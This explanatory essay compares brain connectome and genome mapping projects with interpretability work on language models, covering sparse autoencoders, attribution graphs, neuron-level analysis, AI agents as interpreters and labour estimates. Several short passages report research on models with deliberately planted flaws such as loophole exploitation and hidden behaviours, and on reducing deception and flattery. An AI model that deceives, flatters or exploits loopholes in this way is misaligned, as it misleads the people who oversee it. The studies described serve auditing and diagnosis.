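The schedule is just as demanding. E11 Bio planned to map about ten times as much tissue each year as the year before, starting from the 0.01 cubic millimetres it published in October 2025. At that rate, it would reach the roughly 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain in mid-2030. Marblestone and Payne's proposal would be faster, with 10 cubic millimetres mapped in the first year of funding and a complete male mouse brain by the end of the second.

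### Progress in 2026

In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger described reconstructing whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach". Google had recently begun work on a small section of a mouse brain, and they expected reconstructing the whole mouse brain to need more innovations like MoGen. Proofreading of the MICrONS block continues, and a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health lets researchers request the neurons they want corrected next.

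Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images that became FlyWire, is among the people best placed to map a whole mouse brain. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) reports that he does not plan to look for another "Mount Everest" connectome. He is instead building a service that will image smaller samples for biologists who lack access to the technology, so that they can compare one piece of tissue with another.

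## Language models: what has been mapped, and with whose labour

Mapping a language model requires no imaging, unlike mapping a mouse brain, so nearly all the work lies in the later stages. Each has a rough counterpart in the fly projects:

| Stage | Fly connectome | Language model | Who does the work on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing into parts | Software outlines the cells and proofreaders correct them | A second network learns a dictionary of features | Machines, after people choose the settings |
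| Labelling | Researchers match neurons to cell types | Another model describes what activates each feature | Machines, with people checking samples |
| Tracing connections | Software detects synapses | Software calculates how features affect one another on one prompt | Machines calculate and people interpret |

Proofreading is missing from the last column, because there is no image of a feature for a person to check.

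### Sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to divide language models into parts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), applied the method to activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024 and has since replaced several times.

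A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes the list of activations *x* and calculates a strength for each feature:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the pattern of activations that turns feature *i* on, and *b*ᵢ shifts the threshold. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *b*₀ + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

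Training adjusts all these numbers, over a great many tokens, to make the following total as small as possible (taking every direction to have length 1):

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the first two features can rebuild them exactly with strengths of 3 and 4. The third feature can also rebuild them exactly, with a strength of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the pair and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

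The penalty also causes the autoencoder to discard weak signals. If the activations are (3, 0.04), using the first feature alone leaves an error of 0.04² = 0.0016 and a penalty of 0.3, for a total of 0.3016. Adding the second feature at 0.04 removes the error but raises the total to 0.304. The total is therefore lower without the second feature, even if the model uses it.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The figure of 34 million is misleading because 65 per cent of those features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

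Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them when asked. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features. However, a concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

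The fly maps also have large gaps, but their makers can measure them in meaningful units. The BANC team, for example, knows how many receiving sites it detected and how many of those belong to no identified neuron. Templeton and colleagues could measure how much variation their features left unexplained, but not how many features would be needed to explain it.

### No membrane to check against

Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. The middle dictionary has two in its place, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. If these were neurons, a proofreader could check the membranes to see whether the small dictionary had merged eleven cells or the large one had split one cell into eleven. For features, there may be no correct answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to cells in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*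 but warn that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

A larger dictionary can capture features that a smaller one misses, but its entries are not necessarily basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace a similar feature that was already there. Others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed something. The researchers then trained another autoencoder on a dictionary's directions and found that many features could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

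Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same model, can also differ because training starts from random numbers. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured this by pairing up the features from two runs and averaging how closely their directions matched. With a well-chosen type of autoencoder, they reached an average of 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical dictionaries. They argue that researchers should aim for such agreement and report it routinely. Schlegel and colleagues similarly required each fly cell type to reappear in a second brain, though they were comparing different animals rather than two divisions of the same network.

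Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are real either, because a method can produce the same artefact every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

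Readable features are therefore weak evidence by themselves, though this doesn't mean that every feature of a trained model is an artefact. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Fly researchers already do something similar when they shuffle a connectome and check whether their model still works.

### Descriptions written by another model

The passages that activate 12 million features are too many for people to read, so a second language model writes the descriptions. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus. They scored its descriptions by correlating the activity predicted from each description with the real activity, as Cunningham and colleagues had done for GPT-4's descriptions.

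A feature might have activity of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 on five words, with the 8 on "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge" and the 6 on "Alcatraz". A model given the description "the Golden Gate Bridge" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of about 0.75 with the actual activity. The description "San Francisco landmarks" would score higher because the model would predict activity on both words. The score therefore penalises a description that is too narrow, and it would also penalise one that is too broad.

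By this measure, 100 randomly chosen features of Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly easier to describe than 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. For the four features they examined most closely, text that activated the feature strongly almost always fitted the description, while text that activated it weakly was often only loosely related.

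They had more trouble measuring the opposite error, where the concept is present but the feature does not activate. This requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, which is hard to assemble for something like "inner conflict". They did confirm that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. Fly researchers can measure both kinds of error in their synapse detectors by checking the images.

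A feature's label is more trustworthy after someone has tried to disprove it. One feature was active on a misspelled variable in some Python code, so "typos in Python" would have been a reasonable first guess. Templeton and colleagues labelled it "code error" because it also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. They also tested whether the model uses the feature. When they amplified it on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they suppressed it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

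### Attribution graphs

A labelled dictionary lists a model's features but does not show how they connect. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet features in 2024, it noted that researchers had yet to find the circuits they belonged to. Its main tool for finding circuits, the attribution graph, followed in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

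A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the neurons' output from their input using a limited number of active features. These features can then replace the neurons, giving a "replacement model" made of more readable parts. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

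The replacement is imperfect. In a smaller test model, the largest set of features gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match on easier tokens was probably better. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and fix the attention layers' behaviour as it was on that prompt. The outputs then match exactly, and the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight.

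Suppose a "Texas" feature receives a total input of 3. A "Dallas" feature active at 4 contributes 2 through a weight of 0.5, and a "state" feature active at 3 contributes 0.6 through a weight of 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from an error node. The graph would show all three contributions, but the error node has no inputs, so the 0.4 can't be traced any further back. Axons that enter the MICrONS block from outside present a similar problem.

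Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Software removes the less important parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and a graph that explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The smaller graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher then reads the features' descriptions and example texts, follows the main paths, and groups similar features by hand.

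Lindsey and colleagues start with a prompt asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The Dallas features also contribute to the answer directly. The researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

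In another graph, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before Claude began writing a line of verse. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" before the line began made the model write a line ending in "habit". The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the dictionary missed some of the planned words.

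The paper acknowledges that these are success stories. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs show which information the attention layers moved between tokens, but not why they moved it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

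Those hours go into a different kind of work from proofreading. FlyWire's average edit took 79 seconds, and a second proofreader could tell whether it was right. Each edit also stayed in the map, where it helped everyone who later used that neuron. The reader of an attribution graph has to decide what a group of features means and which paths matter. The resulting graph applies to only one prompt, although the feature labels can be reused. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across all prompts, which would be closer to a wiring diagram. Interference between features made most of these connections hard to interpret, though the researchers used them to work out how the model adds small numbers.

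Other groups can at least repeat the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode later replicated and extended it.

### Sparser models and readable neurons

Researchers would not need a dictionary if a model's own parts were readable, and one way to make them readable is to build the model differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything that a model did not need for a particular task.

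One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the right kind of quotation mark. The small circuit that remained detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the text. This result is much cleaner than an attribution graph, but making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. The researchers had difficulty keeping their circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a commercial model has. They had only preliminary results on using the method to explain ordinary models.

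Ordinary neurons may have been readable all along. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to produce. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "poles", since the two sides can do different things. The essay's estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, is that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

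Much of the change comes from how one reads a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a mixture of unrelated things, but its training history shows how each use grew out of the last. This argument is reasonable, but it also gives the interpreter more freedom to find a connection. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

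Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active both on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the Gospels. The questions seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

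They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so changing one neuron seldom makes the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a researcher may still be able to tell from them how the model recalls the fact.

Using neurons as the units of the map would avoid one of the main weaknesses of feature dictionaries, which is that the features change when somebody trains another autoencoder. A model has a fixed set of neurons, so in that respect a neuron is more like a cell with a membrane. But the ambiguity would move from dividing the network to labelling it, because people would still have to decide whether two uses of a neuron are one function or two.

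Readable neurons may also be too numerous to reason with. In Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Goodfire's researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they were studying in another Qwen model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Within each of the four families of conventional models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

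| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent is about whether each neuron makes sense by itself, which the reply does not test, so both could be right. An explanation that involves a quarter of a million neurons on every token is very long, even if each neuron has a clear label. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement models have on the order of a hundred active features per token, but they reproduce the original model much less faithfully.

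### AI agents as interpreters

Templeton and colleagues tested the "code error" label by hand in 2024. By late 2026, AI agents were doing much of this work, choosing experiments as well as writing descriptions. Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons, then checked the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, a second model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison, because even a loose description such as "American states" would separate most passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones. Shiu and colleagues' screen of fly neurons had the same weakness.

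A correlation score measures only whether predicted and real activity rise and fall together. A harder test checked whether the description captured what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activity that another model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent as much damage as their method could have repaired at best.

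Finally, they had a model write new text from the description. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description has identified a strong trigger, but the test would not reveal a second, rarer one.

People still catch mistakes that such scores can miss. Cammarata found that an automated tool had labelled a neuron for the *Titanic* as having several unrelated functions. The neuron was often active just before the word "boat", but the tool had used only the preceding text. A mistake like this affects every neuron the tool examines, so carefully reading a few cases can improve thousands of labels.

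Researchers can also check labels by testing whether they help with a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick out neurons that should indicate harmful text. These neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

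How far agents could take over the rest of the work is less clear. The best evidence comes from alignment research in general, not from interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each fault came with a measurement, so an agent could try a method and check whether the score improved.

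Agents do much worse at judging research that has no such measurement. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

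If the same holds for interpretability, agents should do well at labelling, where a description can be tested by whether it predicts a neuron's activity. They would be less reliable at deciding what a circuit means and whether the explanation is any good, which took Anthropic's researchers hours per prompt.

The leading laboratories are meanwhile putting less effort into complete maps. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to decompose models fully, now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need other ways to find out what a model is doing. The team now spends much of its time investigating particular cases of misbehaviour, which does not require a complete map. Google DeepMind's team had announced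 a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

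## Costs and automation across the cases

Software can now label a language model's features with little human help, whereas the biological maps took from a few minutes to several weeks of human work per part. Comparing the projects shows where automation saved the most labour and allows a rough estimate of what a complete map of a language model would cost if people had to check it.

The genome centres recorded their labour in money, the fly teams estimated theirs in hours, and the worm team's effort is known only in calendar years. The table also includes *Eyewire II*, a 2026 map of the mouse retina. In 12 months, 111 people corrected more than 25,000 of its roughly 100,000 cells.

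| Map | Parts | Human effort | Effort per part | What machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 302 neurons | A small team, about 15 years | Two and a half weeks of the team's time | Almost nothing | Slicing, tracing, listing synapses |
| First human genome sequence | 3 billion letters | $500 million to $1 billion, including machines | 17–33 cents | Reading letters, finding overlaps | Preparing DNA, closing gaps |
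| First manual annotation of human genes | About 20,000 protein-coding genes, plus others | One team, about 13 years | About 1,500 protein-coding genes a year for the team | Searching for matching RNA and proteins | Building each transcript |
| Hemibrain (fly), 2020 | 25,000 neurons | Over 50 person-years | At least 4 hours | Tracing, detecting synapses | Correcting, defining cell types |
| FlyWire, BANC and male fly | 139,000–167,000 neurons each | 33–44 person-years each | Half an hour | Tracing, detecting synapses, suggesting labels | Correcting, reviewing labels |
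| Mouse retina, 2026 | 25,000 cells so far | 111 people over 12 months | 2–41 minutes, depending on cell type | Tracing | Correcting |
| Whole mouse brain (forecasts) | 70 million neurons | 3,600 to 1 million person-years | 6 minutes to 29 hours | Tracing, some correcting | Remaining corrections |
| Claude 3 Sonnet's features | 34 million, about 12 million in use | No published total | Very little | Finding and describing features | Choosing settings, checking samples |
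| Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits | One graph per prompt | No published total | A few hours per prompt | Calculating the graph | Reading, grouping, testing |

Some mouse neurons can be corrected quickly. In the retina, the median ganglion cell took 39 minutes, while one axon in the MICrONS block can take more than two weeks. A ganglion cell's axon soon leaves the retina for the brain, so proofreaders have little of it to follow. Fibre length may therefore be a better guide to proofreading time than the number of cells. Dorkenwald and colleagues measured 149 metres of fibre in the FlyWire brain, so its proofreaders covered about 2.3 millimetres an hour. If a mouse brain has 4 kilometres of fibre per cubic millimetre, proofreading it in 3,600 person-years would require about 280 millimetres an hour.

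The forecasts for the mouse brain are also less independent than they look. Wellcome's report estimates that proofreading would take 100,000 person-years, but Mineault and colleagues, citing the same report, give 300,000 to 1 million, or over 97 per cent of the project's budget. Wellcome's $7–21 billion would fit the higher range if a proofreader cost about $22,000 a year. MoGen's developers imply a figure of 3,600 person-years, which is almost exactly 300,000 divided by 84, the largest gain reported for PATHFINDER. Their figure is probably the old estimate with the best-case gain applied. If so, it is not new evidence that proofreading would be that quick.

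### Better measurements or better software

Genome sequencing is the best evidence that the largest savings come from new ways of measuring. Improvements to the Sanger method cut the cost of sequencing by a factor of 13, and after the switch to new machines it fell by a further factor of about 13,600. Longer reads later closed gaps that the older methods could not, and long RNA reads helped GENCODE's annotators automate their work.

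Software has saved more work in connectomics. Biologists first traced neurons in the FlyWire images by hand, and later ran segmentation software on the same images. Galili, Jefferis and Costa (2022), in *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour*, estimate that automation cut the work of mapping a fly's central brain, about 40,000 neurons, from around 2,000 person-years to about 30, or from roughly 100 hours per neuron to an hour and a half.

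Better images help. Scheffer and colleagues credit the hemibrain's imaging method, which had the same resolution in all three dimensions, with speeding up both segmentation and proofreading. The male fly connectome's proofreaders, who also had such images, obtained more connections per hour than FlyWire's but still spent slightly longer on each neuron.

The roundworm case is also evidence of savings from software, though weaker evidence than it first appears. Donna Albertson had already annotated almost all of the old micrographs with pens when Emmons and his colleagues used software to finish the male tail, so some of the saving came from her labour.

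For the mouse, researchers are trying both a new kind of measurement (barcodes) and better software (PATHFINDER), but the published results do not compare them on the same tissue. Better recording would help little with language models, because researchers can already record every number exactly. A better choice of units might have a similar effect, for example if neurons turn out to be more useful than features.

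### What later maps inherit

A first map has made later ones cheaper in most of these cases, but mainly at the labelling stage. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that the BANC team could reuse existing cell types for most neurons in its map. By contrast, only a fifth of the hemibrain's cell types had appeared in earlier literature, according to Galili and colleagues. Labels have also become more stable, and Berg and colleagues had to revise those of only about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons.

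The time needed for correction has not fallen in the same way. Galili and colleagues say that comparing maps speeds up proofreading, yet proofreading took about half an hour per neuron for each of the three later fly maps. An earlier map can show that a reconstructed neuron is missing a branch, but somebody still has to find the branch in the new images.

The same is true of the worm. Every neuron already has a name, but *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* describes a method in which people still trace each neuron through the images and three annotators independently mark the synapses. A reference helps more with human genomes, because software can align new reads to it instead of assembling them and can copy most of the gene annotations from it. The first mouse brain to be mapped would have no whole-brain reference, though researchers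 could train proofreading programs on corrections to smaller samples.

A map of a language model would apply to every copy of it, but might be of little use for the next model. Even two feature dictionaries for the same model do not match perfectly. But in the 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, describes universality, the idea that different networks tend to develop similar circuits. If this holds well enough, researchers could transfer labels between models much as they do between flies.

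### Better maps instead of smaller bills

Researchers have often used the time they saved to make a larger or more complete map. The later fly maps took 33 to 44 person-years each, not much less than the hemibrain's 50, but they contain about six times as many neurons. Huang and colleagues automated four person-years' worth of work attaching fragments, which gave the male fly team a more complete map. Worm researchers then mapped animals of different ages, and GENCODE used its new pipeline to add transcripts.

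Genome sequencing is a partial exception. Most people who sequence a human genome accept an incomplete one and keep the savings, although some researchers have spent the savings on complete assemblies. Anthropic's researchers, who study language models, went from a dictionary of 1 million features to one of 34 million.

It is hard to know when a map is good enough. By September 2024, Bae and colleagues had recorded 1,046,656 edits in the MICrONS block, about a third as many as FlyWire needed for a whole fly brain, and the neurons still varied in completeness. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, propose tracking simple measures of the whole network that level off predictably as proofreading continues. A team can then estimate its progress without knowing the correct map. Feature dictionaries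 may have no comparable stopping point, since Cunningham and colleagues found no level of sparsity that stood out.

### Why the bottleneck moves

Once machines take over one stage of a project, another stage limits its speed. In genomics, faster sequencing made assembly the limiting stage, followed by annotation and now the interpretation of individual variants. After mapping the worm's wiring, biologists still had to measure what the connections do.

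The new bottleneck is sometimes an earlier stage, and it is not always a manual one. In 2020, Scheffer and colleagues regarded imaging time as the main obstacle to larger volumes. Martinez and colleagues now call proofreading the dominant cost. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest software reduces the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, so imaging may soon be the main obstacle again.

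A simple rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, describes the effect. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share *p* of it becomes *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole job therefore becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* = 84, the results are:

| Share of the work made 84 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job |
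|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 16.3 |
| 99% | 45.9 |
| 100% | 84 |

If automation leaves 5 per cent of the work as slow as before, the whole job can become at most 20 times faster, however fast the rest becomes. The same arithmetic applies to costs. If proofreading is 97 per cent of a mouse project's budget and becomes 84 times cheaper, the whole project becomes 24 times cheaper. Imaging and everything else, originally 3 per cent of the budget, would then be 72 per cent of the new budget.

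A stage counts as automated only if people do not have to redo it. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could proofread neurons. The models scored 52 to 82 per cent at identifying a segment's type of structure, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for guessing. They answered 75 to 85 per cent of questions about repairing split errors correctly, but even the best model did worse than experts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But if a program gets 15 per cent of its repairs wrong and nobody can tell which, a person has to check them all, so much of the labour remains.

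### An illustrative estimate for a language model

Suppose people had to examine each of the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary for half an hour, the time a fly neuron takes. Nobody has shown that this is the right amount of time for a feature, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast:

34,000,000 × 0.5 hours ÷ 2,000 hours ≈ 8,500 person-years

If all the work became 84 times faster, it would take about 100 person-years. If 5 per cent of it stayed manual, it would take about 520 person-years, including 425 for the manual part.

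The number of features matters at least as much as the speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

| Features | No automation | All work 84 times faster | 5% left manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million (those in use) | 3,000 person-years | 36 | 180 |
| 34 million | 8,500 | 100 | 520 |
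| 1 billion | 250,000 | 3,000 | 15,300 |

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. About that many people proofread the BANC fly connectome. A team of 150 would need three and a half years to do 520 person-years of work, and about a century to do 15,300 person-years.

This estimate covers only the inspection of features already found. It leaves out features missing from the dictionary, such as those for about 40 per cent of London's boroughs. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If even 5 per cent were wrong, the map would contain 1.7 million errors.

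Checking the interactions between features could take as long again. FlyWire has 2.7 million connections of at least five synapses, or about 20 for each connected neuron. If each of the 34 million features also had 20 important connections, and each connection took 79 seconds to check (the average time for a FlyWire edit), checking them all would take about 7,500 more person-years without automation. Each feature may have far more than 20, because features do not have to touch to interact. The estimate also excludes the time needed to explain how the features produce the model's behaviour.

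### Where the comparison breaks down

Person-years may be the wrong unit for language models, because software interpreters can be copied. If an AI agent could examine a feature properly in half an hour, 10,000 copies running continuously would finish all 34 million in 71 days, whereas no fly laboratory could hire 10,000 trained proofreaders for ten weeks. The cost of examining the features would then be mostly computing power.

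Agents can also rerun a model as often as needed, and Ho argues that this should make neural networks easier to understand than biological systems. He also expects automated labelling, unlike human proofreading, to improve as language models do.

But copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes. Three copies of a model may agree because they share a blind spot, so their agreement is a weaker check than agreement among three people who independently mark a worm's synapses. Adding copies also does not solve the problem of judging whether an explanation is good, which is what AI agents did worst at in the tests on safety research proposals.

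The comparison is also too favourable to language models in some respects. Features, unlike neurons, have no membranes separating them, so a new method of dividing the network could make an existing list of features obsolete.

Companies also replace their models within months. Biologists still use the worm's wiring diagram after forty years, and a reference genome remains useful for decades because the species changes slowly. A map that took 150 people three and a half years would probably describe a model that few people still used. It could still teach researchers about networks in general, but its value for checking a current product would depend on how much of the map applied to the newer model.

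### Forecasts of decoded models

Asked in the Sequoia podcast whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network, Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and invited the hosts to hold him to it. But he added that success might require rethinking what a model's basic units of computation are.

That qualification makes the date hard to defend. The Human Genome Project finished early, but it started with a known way to read DNA and an agreed unit, the letter. A gapless sequence still took another 19 years. A closer precedent is David Dalrymple's failed prediction that the worm would be solved by 2020, which depended on data nobody yet had.

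Ho's forecast likewise depends on a discovery, and past savings from automation are little help in predicting when one will come. Cammarata's case for readable neurons, which came from Ho's company, could be the kind of rethinking Ho had in mind. It also shows that researchers were still debating the basic units in October 2026, little more than a year before 2028.

Amodei makes a more modest forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He calls this an "MRI for AI". Just as an MRI does not identify every cell, a diagnostic tool for models might not need to identify every feature. The biological projects offer some support for this, since laboratories made discoveries with FlyWire and MICrONS long before either map was finished.

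Amodei also describes an early test in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, those teams knew there was a flaw to find. A reliable scan would also have to detect problems that nobody had planted, and give few false alarms on models without flaws.

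The step from reading to diagnosis can take a long time, as it has in genetics. A human genome now costs a few hundred dollars to sequence, yet only about 2 per cent of known missense variants have been clearly classified as harmful or harmless. Researchers can test a model far faster than doctors can follow patients, so progress with neural networks could be quicker, and Amodei's range is plausible. Anthropic has a much tighter target, which is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei worries that extremely powerful AI could arrive by then, before the tools are ready.

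Both men have a stake in optimism, since Ho's company sells interpretability and Amodei's has invested in it, and both call for more people and money in their essays. Their forecasts also differ in what would count as success, which is diagnosis for Amodei and figuring everything out for Ho. The shift towards practical work that Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025, and Anthropic's in 2026, fits Amodei's goal better.

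## From a complete map to an explanation

In biology, maps have often not led to explanations, although forecasts that AI models will be decoded assume that a good enough map will. Some maps left out variables that affect behaviour, some divided the system into the wrong units, and some accounts predicted behaviour well but were too large for anyone to grasp. More measurement can fix the omissions, but it does not supply better units or a shorter account, so it matters which of these problems arise in neural networks.

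### What held the biological maps back

Missing variables account for much of the trouble with the roundworm. Its wiring diagram is small, and biologists agree on what a neuron is, but Randi and colleagues found signals that bypass the wiring. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showed in simulations that even exact wiring often doesn't determine a network's activity if the properties of single neurons are unknown. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) list other variables that standard images don't show, including each cell's receptors and ion channels. They also mention neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly altering it.

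A well-traced map can still be divided into the wrong units, as happened with the hemibrain's cell types. Proofreaders had traced the neurons well, but other researchers could not reliably find about a third of the types in a second fly. The problem may be worse for larger parts of a brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that biologists have a fairly satisfying account of how a single neuron works but do not know what the next larger unit is, or whether the brain has a hierarchy of units.

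AlphaGenome and Evo 2 predict the effects of changes in DNA, but they use more numbers than anyone can follow. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) offers a useful standard, defining reverse engineering as a faithful summary that economically preserves how a system computes its output as well as the output itself.

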